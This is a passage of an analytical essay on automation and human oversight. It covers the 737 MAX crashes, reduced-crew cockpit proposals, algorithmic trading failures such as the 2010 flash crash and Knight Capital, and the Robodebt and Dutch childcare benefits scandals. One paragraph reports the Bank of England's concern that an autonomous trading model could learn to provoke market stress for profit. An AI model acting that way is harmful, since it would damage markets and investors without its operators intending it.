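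Boeing and the FAA then told pilots to use the existing procedure. In December an FAA analysis estimated that without a software fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots cut power to the tail motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

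Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days. When the FAA let it return in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors, acted only once for each event and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

The case only partly fits normalization of deviance. Nobody at Boeing had seen MCAS fail in flight during its development, so the company had no series of anomalies to accept. The months between the crashes come closer to Vaughan's cycle, with a known danger, an official review and a decision to continue. Concealment also played a larger part than at NASA. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that House investigators found Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. The investigators worked for the committee's Democratic majority, but Boeing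 itself admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. Structural secrecy can explain why the FAA staff who approved the manual did not know what FAA flight-test staff knew, but not deliberate deception.

### What the accident record can show

Flying became much safer over the same decades, while automation kept expanding. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement.

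The best evidence that automation helped make flying safer comes from particular kinds of accident. Airbus groups airliners into four generations and finds that each has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before. Crashes into terrain became rarer on aircraft with electronic maps and ground warnings, and losses of control became rarer on aircraft with envelope protection. If newer aircraft were safer only because richer airlines with better training flew them, the gains should not match the purpose of each device so closely. But Airbus has an interest in this finding because it sells the newest generation, and engines, weather forecasts, radar, simulators and crew training also improved. The accident record does not show how much of the 39-fold improvement is due to automation.

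Even some opponents of further automation accept that past automation has made flying safer. The German pilots' union warned that removing a pilot could endanger "the existing trend" of rising safety through automation. Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab* reproduces the union's statement in German.

A falling average risk can also hide a dangerous step. The two MAX crashes happened in a fleet of fewer than 400 aircraft while worldwide risk was near its lowest. Almost all the evidence on modern jets comes from automation with two pilots on board, so it cannot show what would happen with one.

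### One pilot in the cruise

EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every passenger jet. In 2017, the aircraft manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to examine flying with fewer. *Multiplying Engagement* (2026), by the American pilots' union ALPA, describes two phases in the proposal. In the first, extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise while the other rested. In the second, single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole way with occasional help from the ground.

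EASA began work on rules for the first phase and commissioned a study of whether one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as the usual two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. It concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe.

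One reason was that a pilot notices when a colleague falls ill. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to detect a subtle incapacity, and the researchers found no instrument that could match a person across the whole range of symptoms. Another reason was sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. In an emergency, the pilot flying would have to cope alone while the other recovered, and participants doubted that a captain would sit and wait.

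The lack of cross-checking was a third problem. In one simulated failure, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned. In one experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high levels of fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Lone pilots also could not go to the toilet.

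Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just interrupted single-pilot flying, although the resting pilot was already awake when the fire began. The experiments were small, and manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems they planned to use. Reduced crews would also give pilots more chances to sleep. Pilots already report fatigue when flying with a colleague beside them. In AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026), 76.8 per cent of 7,200 respondents said they had had a microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. A pilots' association that opposes reduced crews published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer.

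The next step already had a precedent, since European rules let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes in the cockpit while the other flies. Rutten and colleagues tested a period of 150 minutes with one pilot away from the cockpit, and noted that pilots already sometimes fly alone for a while. They compared the proposal with the full two-pilot standard, though an advocate could present it as a longer nap. They asked what would replace each thing the second pilot did. The burden of proof was on those who wanted to go ahead, unlike on the eve of the Challenger launch, so details the manufacturers had not provided counted against the proposal.

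EASA had started to retreat before the study appeared. In January 2025 it moved its target date from 2027 to 2030 and redirected the work from single-pilot cruise to "smart cockpits" that help two pilots, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). Its leadership had also changed. The director who had led the agency for ten years was an outspoken supporter of single-pilot operations, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, which relays reporting by Politico. In July 2025 a bipartisan group of US senators asked the FAA to oppose the European concept, ALPA (2025) reported. Politics and organized opposition therefore contributed to the refusal, along with evidence.

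EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists even the smart-cockpit rulemaking as on hold. It also opens new work to amend the rule for changed aircraft designs and to bring the alerting systems of already certified airliners closer to current standards. EASA has not permanently ruled out reduced crews, and it expects to publish a fully revised plan towards the end of 2026.

Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to gain little economic benefit from flying with one pilot in the cruise unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and found no sign that regulators planned to. If regulators ever allowed one pilot in the cruise, those limits would probably come under pressure next.

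EASA says that any future proposal will have to be based on data from new cockpit technology in normal two-pilot flights. Such data can show whether the technology helps a crew. But like the refund software's record under clerks' supervision, it will be much weaker evidence of how the technology would perform without the second pilot.

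## Why a competitive step is hard to reverse: algorithmic trading

Airlines cannot fly with one pilot in the cruise until EASA changes its rules, so the old practice continues until then. In share trading, a firm could usually hand the next decision to a computer as soon as its software was ready, and firms that waited lost business. In the United States, computers went from delivering orders in the 1970s to making most trades by about 2009.

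Algorithmic trading is any trading in which a program chooses the timing, price, size or destination of an order. High-frequency trading is the fastest kind. High-frequency firms trade with their own money, cancel most of their orders within moments, and try to end each day with almost no open positions.

### From the trading floor to the server

For most of the twentieth century, each stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a "specialist" on the trading floor who ran the market in it. He matched buyers with sellers and traded with his own money when one side was missing. His position on the floor gave him an advantage, and in return the exchange required him to keep quoting prices to both sides and to dampen sudden price moves.

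In 1976, the NYSE's first order-routing system only carried small orders to the specialist, who still handled the trade. In the 1990s electronic networks began matching orders without a specialist, and in 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wrote rules for them. In 2001 the markets switched from quoting prices in sixteenths of a dollar to cents. Traders could now beat a rival's price by one cent, so prices changed more often and each trade earned less. According to the Chicago Fed's *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed*, human traders struggled to absorb the extra data, which hastened the move from the floor to screens and then to computers that make trading decisions on their own.

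The NYSE held out longest against automation, partly because a rule protected it. Traders elsewhere could not simply ignore the NYSE floor's price when it was the best, even though a specialist might take many seconds to respond. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005 and put into effect by 2007, protected only prices that a computer could accept at once. In October 2006 the NYSE opened its quotes to fully automatic trading. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) compares trading in NYSE-listed shares before and after these changes.

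| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of trading in its own listed shares | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Average time for the NYSE to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades a day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The exchange became fourteen times faster but still lost two-thirds of its market share because the same rules made it easier for rival venues to compete.

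### How much trading computers do

Estimates of the high-frequency share of trading depend heavily on who counts as a high-frequency trader and which trades go into the total. Brattle Group's *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2011), a consultancy's newsletter, put it at less than 10 per cent of US share trades at the start of the 2000s and more than 70 per cent of trading on exchanges by 2011. But exchanges handled only 64 per cent of all shares traded in September 2009, so 70 per cent of exchange trading could be as little as 45 per cent of all trading.

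In 2010 the SEC reported that estimates of high-frequency trading's share of US stock trading volume were typically 50 per cent or higher. It had no count of its own and relied on newspaper and agency reports. Other estimates range from 60 to 73 per cent for 2009 and fall to about half by 2012. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service cited a figure of about 55 per cent. A limited search found no newer US estimate with an explanation of how it was calculated.

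Estimates of high-frequency trading's market share depend heavily on which firms are counted. In a 2014 study of trading in 100 European shares in May 2013, Europe's securities regulator, ESMA, found that firms whose main business was high-frequency trading accounted for 24 per cent of the value traded. The share was 43 per cent when ESMA counted any firm that changed or cancelled orders very quickly.

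Algorithmic trading as a whole exceeds all of these figures, because it also includes the programs that pension funds and brokers use to sell large holdings gradually. Quote traffic is another sign of the change. According to *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets* (2015), traders sent almost 460 times as many quotes in 2012 as in 2000, and the share that led to a trade fell from 60 to 3 per cent.

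### Why a slow firm cannot stay slow

A market maker is a firm that earns its living by offering to buy a share at, say, $20.00 and sell it at $20.01. On most trades it earns a cent a share. Sometimes news raises the price before the firm can change its offer, and someone buys from it at the old price. If this happens on 10 of every 100 shares it trades, and it loses five cents on each, it earns 90 cents on the other shares, loses 50, and keeps 40.

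A faster rival now gets to the front of the queue for half of the ordinary trades. The slow firm earns 45 cents on those it has left, still loses 50 cents on the stale offers, and so loses 5 cents overall. It could quote wider prices, but then it would lose ordinary customers as well. Buying faster computers or leaving the business makes more sense.

Once enough firms have bought the computers, they keep paying for them without gaining an advantage. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied moments when two investments that both track the S&P 500 index of large US companies briefly had different prices. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each gap hardly changed, but a firm with 2005 equipment could no longer win it. Some AI developers' safety policies include clauses, based on a similar argument,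 that let them relax a limit if competitors do not observe it.

Other participants then adapted to the speed. Brokers wrote programs to cut large orders into small pieces so that fast traders would not notice them, and exchanges rented out space beside their own machines. The SEC noted that high-frequency firms had largely replaced the specialists without taking on their duties to keep quoting and to steady prices. As the specialists' share of trading shrank, those duties covered less and less of the market, without anyone having to argue that markets could do without them.

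Reversal therefore became far harder than it would be for any one firm alone. A trading day lasts six and a half hours, so the 22.1 million daily trades of 2009 came to about 940 a second. If each took the NYSE's 2005 average of 10 seconds, a rough estimate is that 9,500 would be in progress at any moment. People would need fewer trades, since they would trade in larger pieces. At the old average size, the same number of shares would need about 3,500 trades in progress, nearly three times as many as in 2005. Some of the volume would also vanish, because it consists of computers trading with each other. But specialist firms had already closed or changed their business, so even this smaller task would need people nobody was training.

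An exchange can choose to be slower. IEX, which the SEC approved in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second to lessen the advantage of the fastest firms. It has attracted only a few per cent of US trading. Computers still place the orders, so IEX reduces the race for speed without returning any decisions to people.

### 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, produced jointly by the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), traces the fall to a single large order in an already nervous market. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

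High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, mostly to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price had fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. This gave buyers and sellers time to adjust, and the price began to rise.

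The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months, using several programs that considered price and time, along with traders who entered some orders by hand. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

The fall then spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to continue trading. Some traders went back to manual trading, which was a small real test of reversal, but they could follow only a few of their usual shares because volume had risen almost tenfold.

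With so few offers left, some orders were filled at "stub quotes", token prices as low as a cent that market makers posted because a rule required them to always quote. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them. The old duty to keep quoting had been reduced to a formality, and the quotes posted to meet it did harm.

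Using records that identified each trading account, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2010) that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. In the 2017 version, these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Such firms never hold large positions for long. Their trading is enough to keep a market moving on a calm day, but it could not absorb a $4 billion sale, so a record of calm days would not have revealed the weakness.

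Researchers and the futures exchange have disputed how much the one large seller was to blame. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large automated orders that he meant to cancel, and said these orders contributed to the imbalance. He pleaded guilty in 2016. All these explanations involve programs reacting to other programs faster than anyone could intervene.

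### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In late July 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, installed new software on its order router to take part in an NYSE program for small investors. According to the SEC's order, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new orders triggered it.

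When the market opened on 1 August, the faulty server began buying and selling without tracking which orders it had already filled. The SEC found that it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

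WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that Knight's system sent 97 automatic emails identifying an error before the market opened. Staff generally did not read such messages because they were not designed as alerts. When engineers did respond, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which triggered the old function there too. They could still stop the router but did not understand it quickly enough to do so effectively.

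Knight survived on $400 million from outside investors and merged the next year with Getco, a high-frequency trading firm. The failure ended Knight's independence but did not reduce the market's reliance on automated trading.

### Limits that work without people

After May 2010 regulators and exchanges quickly added safeguards. From June 2010 a trial rule paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 price bands began to replace this rule. The bands prevent trades too far from the recent average price, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band. Regulators also tightened the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a steep fall, and banned stub quotes.

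The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, for example against a limit on how much the broker can afford to lose. The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to any control that could stop the router. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule* describes the fine as the first enforcement of the rule.

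All of these limits act automatically, because a person would react too late. They set conditions under which computers must stop, but leave the decisions to trade with the computers. In 2010 the SEC asked whether it should make traders leave each order open for at least a second before cancelling it, which would have slowed the market for everyone at once. It never adopted such a rule. The SEC also had trouble working out what had happened in a crash that lasted minutes, and staff needed almost five months to publish their full findings. To help with this problem, it had proposed a combined record of orders across all venues.

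Automatic limits can cause problems of their own. On the morning of 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply and the price bands triggered almost 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that traders could then no longer price. But the limits have also given people time to respond. In March 2020 the market-wide breakers stopped trading four times, and each time it resumed in an orderly way. That same month the NYSE closed its floor because of the pandemic and trading continued electronically for two months, though the exchange could not have kept trading without its computers.

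### What investors would lose by going back

Algorithmic trading is hard to reverse partly because doing so would give up real benefits. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the spread, the gap between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell. Comparing shares with more and less algorithmic trading could mislead, because algorithms may trade more in shares that are already cheap to trade. The three researchers instead used a change in 2003, when the NYSE began publishing new quotes automatically rather than relying on its staff. The exchange introduced the change to a few shares at a time, on a schedule that had little to do with their spreads at that moment.

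Message traffic rose in the shares that switched, and spreads narrowed in those of large companies. Market makers lost less to better-informed traders. For smaller companies the researchers found no clear effect. They could not observe algorithms directly, so they used the number of messages as a stand-in. Their data came from a period of mostly rising prices, and they left open whether the benefit would last in a crisis.

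The SEC cited separate research on NYSE-listed shares that compared 1993–2000 with 2001–2008. The average cost of crossing the spread on small trades fell from 10.2 to 2.2 cents a share. The number of shares quoted at the best price also fell, from 11,130 to 2,797, so a large seller had to accept a range of prices. Some of that drop came from the switch to pricing in cents, which spread the same orders over more prices. The switch also explains part of the narrowing in spreads, so the staggered change of 2003 is better evidence about algorithms.

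In 2018 Congress ordered a study of the risks and benefits of algorithmic trading. SEC staff (2020) concluded that it had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some kinds might worsen periods of stress. These findings make it hard to call the handover a mistake. They don't settle whether people were right to trust algorithms at each step, because most of the favourable evidence appeared after the step had become hard to reverse.

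### Regulators on AI in trading

Most trading programs in 2010 followed rules that a programmer had written. Newer ones can learn a strategy from data, and their owners may not be able to say what it is. In *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms might rely on the same few models, which could lead them to take similar positions and all sell together in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a model with enough autonomy might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely, without anyone at the firm intending this.

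IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reported in March 2025 that firms already used AI in algorithmic trading, investment research and automated advice. It listed dependence on a few technology suppliers among the risks. This dependence adds a new obstacle to reversal. A trading firm in 2010 could at least read and rewrite its own code, but a firm that builds its trading on another company's model may have neither the model's code nor the staff to replace it.

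The Bank's committee saw possible gains in efficiency from using AI in trading and planned to monitor how firms use it. It did not propose holding AI back from trading.

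## How warnings were discounted in automated welfare decisions: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Knight Capital bore the losses when its software failed, but a welfare agency whose software produces false claims can collect the money from people who never agreed to the software and may not know it exists. This happened in Australia and the Netherlands in the 2010s, and officials in both countries carried on for years after the first warnings.

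Robodebt is the popular name for a program that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in the overview of its report, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints.

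### A debt made by division

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided that sum evenly across the fortnights in that period, a method called income averaging, and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

An invented benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150. A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims the benefit. She then finds a job at $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year without saying when she started.

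| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| What averaging says she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | None |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | $75 | None claimed |
| Supposed overpayment each fortnight | $425 | None |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,525, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises the debt to about $6,078, although she was entitled to all of the $6,500 she had received.

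Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But the department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients had such steady incomes, according to *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026). Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled against Robodebt as a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals.

### The claimant becomes the check

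For years, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's. Its staff picked out about 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to supply details of each payment. Officers sometimes used averaging, often after the recipient had agreed that it matched her real income.

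Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who were badly placed to meet it. The tax office's figure was enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The department asked people to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. If recipients didn't reply, the system averaged their income. It could do the same if they logged in and confirmed that the annual total was correct, and nobody warned them of this.

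On Sheridan and Verplank's scale this was roughly level 6, where the machine acts unless a human objects in time. But the human who could object was the person accused of owing money, and many never learned that they could. The department wrote to addresses that were sometimes years out of date. In its 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. It launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating those trials, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its staff had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

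The Australian government wanted to remove the expense of staff checks. It expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

### What officials did with each warning

Many of the warnings came from lawyers, and the earliest arrived before Robodebt began. Several went to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy. The table combines the Royal Commission's account with tribunal figures from The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

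| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers said that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income | The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that the method of assessing income would not change |
| From 2016 | In 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied with debts calculated by averaging | Human Services corrected the individual debts, did not appeal, and went on averaging |
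| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, described wrong debts and unfair penalties; newspapers reported many cases | Ministers defended the scheme, and the government attacked its critics in the media |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was lawful | Social Services supplied a new in-house opinion that cited no legislation or case, and gave a false explanation of the 2014 advice |
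| August 2018 | An outside law firm, Clayton Utz, wrote in a draft that the law did not permit averaging | The department never had the draft finalized and did not act on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers said that averaging could not prove the debt of a woman who had gone to the Federal Court | Human Services recalculated her debt as nil, hoping to end the case, and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
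| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General said that averaged figures alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on them alone two months later |

The Ombudsman's inquiry did more harm than an ignored warning, because its report became a reason to stop checking the scheme. Human Services staff contributed heavily to the April 2017 report, which did not address whether the scheme had legal authority and found that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. For the next two years, ministers and officials quoted it to journalists, academics and a Senate committee as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

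The tribunal's rulings were not unanimous, and in a further 114 cases it accepted averaging in the circumstances. An appeal to the tribunal's higher level could have settled the disagreement, and the Royal Commission found that Human Services should have referred the rulings to Social Services so that it could consider an appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, later claimants and their lawyers were unlikely to know about them.

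### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the benefits office checks their entitlement afterwards. During the 2010s the office, then part of the tax authority, demanded repayment from tens of thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. Uijlenbroek (2020), the former head of the tax authority, acknowledged in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* that the sums demanded sometimes reached tens of thousands of euros and pushed families into poverty.

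From 2013 the office used software to choose which applications its staff should examine. The software was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new one a risk score. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand, but they were not told why an application had scored high. Between 2016 and 2018, one of the factors in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

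The Dutch data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that the benefits office had acted unlawfully and discriminated by sorting applicants into Dutch and non-Dutch. Eligibility depends on lawful residence, which the office could have checked without this sorting. The authority also found that the office had used nationality when it looked for organized fraud, and that in 2018 it still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens. In December 2021 the authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

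A high score led only to a check, and an all-or-nothing rule determined the size of the debt. For example, a parent with a childcare bill of €12,000 might receive a benefit of €10,000 and be able to prove that she paid all but €500 of her own share. If the office had reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing payment, she would have owed about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have owed the full €10,000.

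The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading for years because it held that the law gave the office no room to weigh the consequences. In October 2019 it ruled that the law did allow a proportionate reduction, although Parliament had not changed the relevant wording.

The office also acted against groups of parents. In 2014 its anti-fraud staff stopped payments to more than 200 families because they used the same childminding agency, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman called the treatment disproportionately harsh. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the office, advised her superiors that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the families, but they did not follow her advice.

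A parliamentary committee that questioned officials and ministers under oath published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It found that parents never stood a chance and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), the government's first response, noted that the committee blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the benefits office. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, stressed the committee's finding that the office often acted under overheated political pressure to fight fraud.

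A second committee, with a broader remit covering anti-fraud policy since the 1990s, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. The report held government, parliament and the courts responsible, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again because the underlying patterns remained.

### What the software did, and what law and policy did

Neither system was advanced by today's standards. Robodebt matched two databases and divided one number by another. The Dutch model was a statistical classifier that ranked applications.

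Robodebt's software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms. But even without these faults, it would have billed the woman in the example for $5,525, because officials had chosen to accept an average as proof. They also chose to place the burden of proof on her and to search back five years.

In the Dutch case, software helped select which parents were checked, and the law, as officials and judges interpreted it, determined how much a parent had to repay over a missing receipt. Random selection would have spread the harm more evenly between Dutch and non-Dutch parents, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have lost the whole benefit. Under a proportionate repayment rule, the biased risk scores would still have been discriminatory, but many of the resulting debts would have been small. The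 office identified the families of 2014 through an inquiry into their childminding agency, so the risk model does not explain their treatment.

Automation mattered more for scale. The Australian department would have needed a much larger staff to carry out 20,000 of its old reviews a week, and officers who had to phone each person would have heard the same objection many times a day.

### When a false debt counts as a saving

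NASA's engineers could inspect a damaged seal after a flight and had to explain the damage before the next one, but when someone paid a false welfare debt without protest, the payment looked the same in the department's accounts as payment of a real debt. The Royal Commission had no doubt that some people paid debts they did not owe because they were in no position to prove otherwise. Failing to reply to a letter led to a debt just as an unconvincing answer did, even if the letter had gone to an old address.

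The people affected had no say in what counted as an acceptable error. Human Services consulted no outside welfare organization when it designed Robodebt, and tested none of the reply screens on recipients before launch. Shuttle crews had little say over the O-rings either, but the loss of a crew stopped flights for more than two years. Robodebt harmed households one at a time, and only later did the press begin to collect their stories, including that of a young man who died by suicide.

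Officials could discount complaints because of who was making them. Ministers presented Robodebt as recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. Someone who believes welfare fraud is common will expect guilty people to complain, so a rise in complaints need not worry them. The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) records the Commission's evidence that such fraud was tiny. Dutch officials made a similar assumption about parents with incomplete paperwork. Once they suspected fraud, they treated a missing receipt as confirmation, though the family might only have kept poor records.

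### How far this was normalization of deviance

Robodebt partly fits the term. Officers had occasionally used averaging before, and its familiarity made the new use look ordinary. The former prime minister Scott Morrison, who as social services minister approved the proposal's development in 2015, still calls averaging a "longstanding practice" (Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*). He has an interest in saying so, but averaging did predate the scheme. Under Robodebt, however, it no longer needed the recipient's agreement or any other evidence.

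Otherwise, the resemblance to the NASA case is weak. NASA's engineers had test results to support their looser limits, but the Australian departments had the legal objection in writing before they raised the first debt, and nobody refuted it. Robodebt also grew in one jump rather than through a long series of small steps that each looked reasonable.

The largest difference between Robodebt and the Challenger launch is concealment. Vaughan found no misconduct behind the launch, but the Royal Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide Robodebt's lack of a legal basis. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people, clearing Morrison and three others but finding that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services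 staff while they prepared the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

Not everyone who ran Robodebt necessarily knew it was unlawful. A caseworker in 2018 could point to Cabinet approval and a favourable report from the Ombudsman. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realize that the advice was misleading. Vaughan's structural secrecy can explain why people far from the original advice saw nothing wrong, but some of what they relied on was deliberately false. Calling the whole affair normalization of deviance would hide the deception and excuse people who knew better.

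The Dutch courts are a closer match for normalization of deviance. Judges applied the strict rule openly, in reasoned decisions, and each ruling became authority for the next, as flight reviews had at NASA. The benefits office fits less well, because it discriminated unlawfully and set aside its own lawyer's advice.

Carney describes a third kind of failure. From 2004 to 2020, Australia's welfare agency used an unlawful method to divide earnings when a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights. Nobody intended or noticed the error. This is not normalization of deviance either, because people have to notice a departure before they can come to accept it.

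The distinction affects the remedy. Vaughan's doubts about deterrence apply less to Robodebt's managers, who had legal advice that should have made them question their actions. Duties to disclose such advice were more relevant. The Royal Commission recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should accompany the proposal when it goes to other agencies and ministers, and that officials should have a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman.

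### Redress, prosecutions and reform

In 2020, Australia's government announced it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It returned $746 million to about 381,000 people and gave up debts worth $1.751 billion in total. Carney puts the full count at 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. A further class-action settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million and brought the bill to about $2.4 billion, well above the $1.7 billion the original package was supposed to save.

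Nobody has faced criminal charges over Robodebt. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell* recounts that the commission's inspector then found that the commissioner had committed "officer misconduct" by not fully withdrawing from that decision. When the new investigation ended in March 2026, the commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) quotes the reaction of a Melbourne woman who had $11,500 taken from her bank account by the welfare agency without warning.

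The government has adopted the Royal Commission's recommendations on budget proposals and dealings with the Ombudsman. The Commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions and a consistent legal framework for them, with published rules and a clear route to review. In March 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

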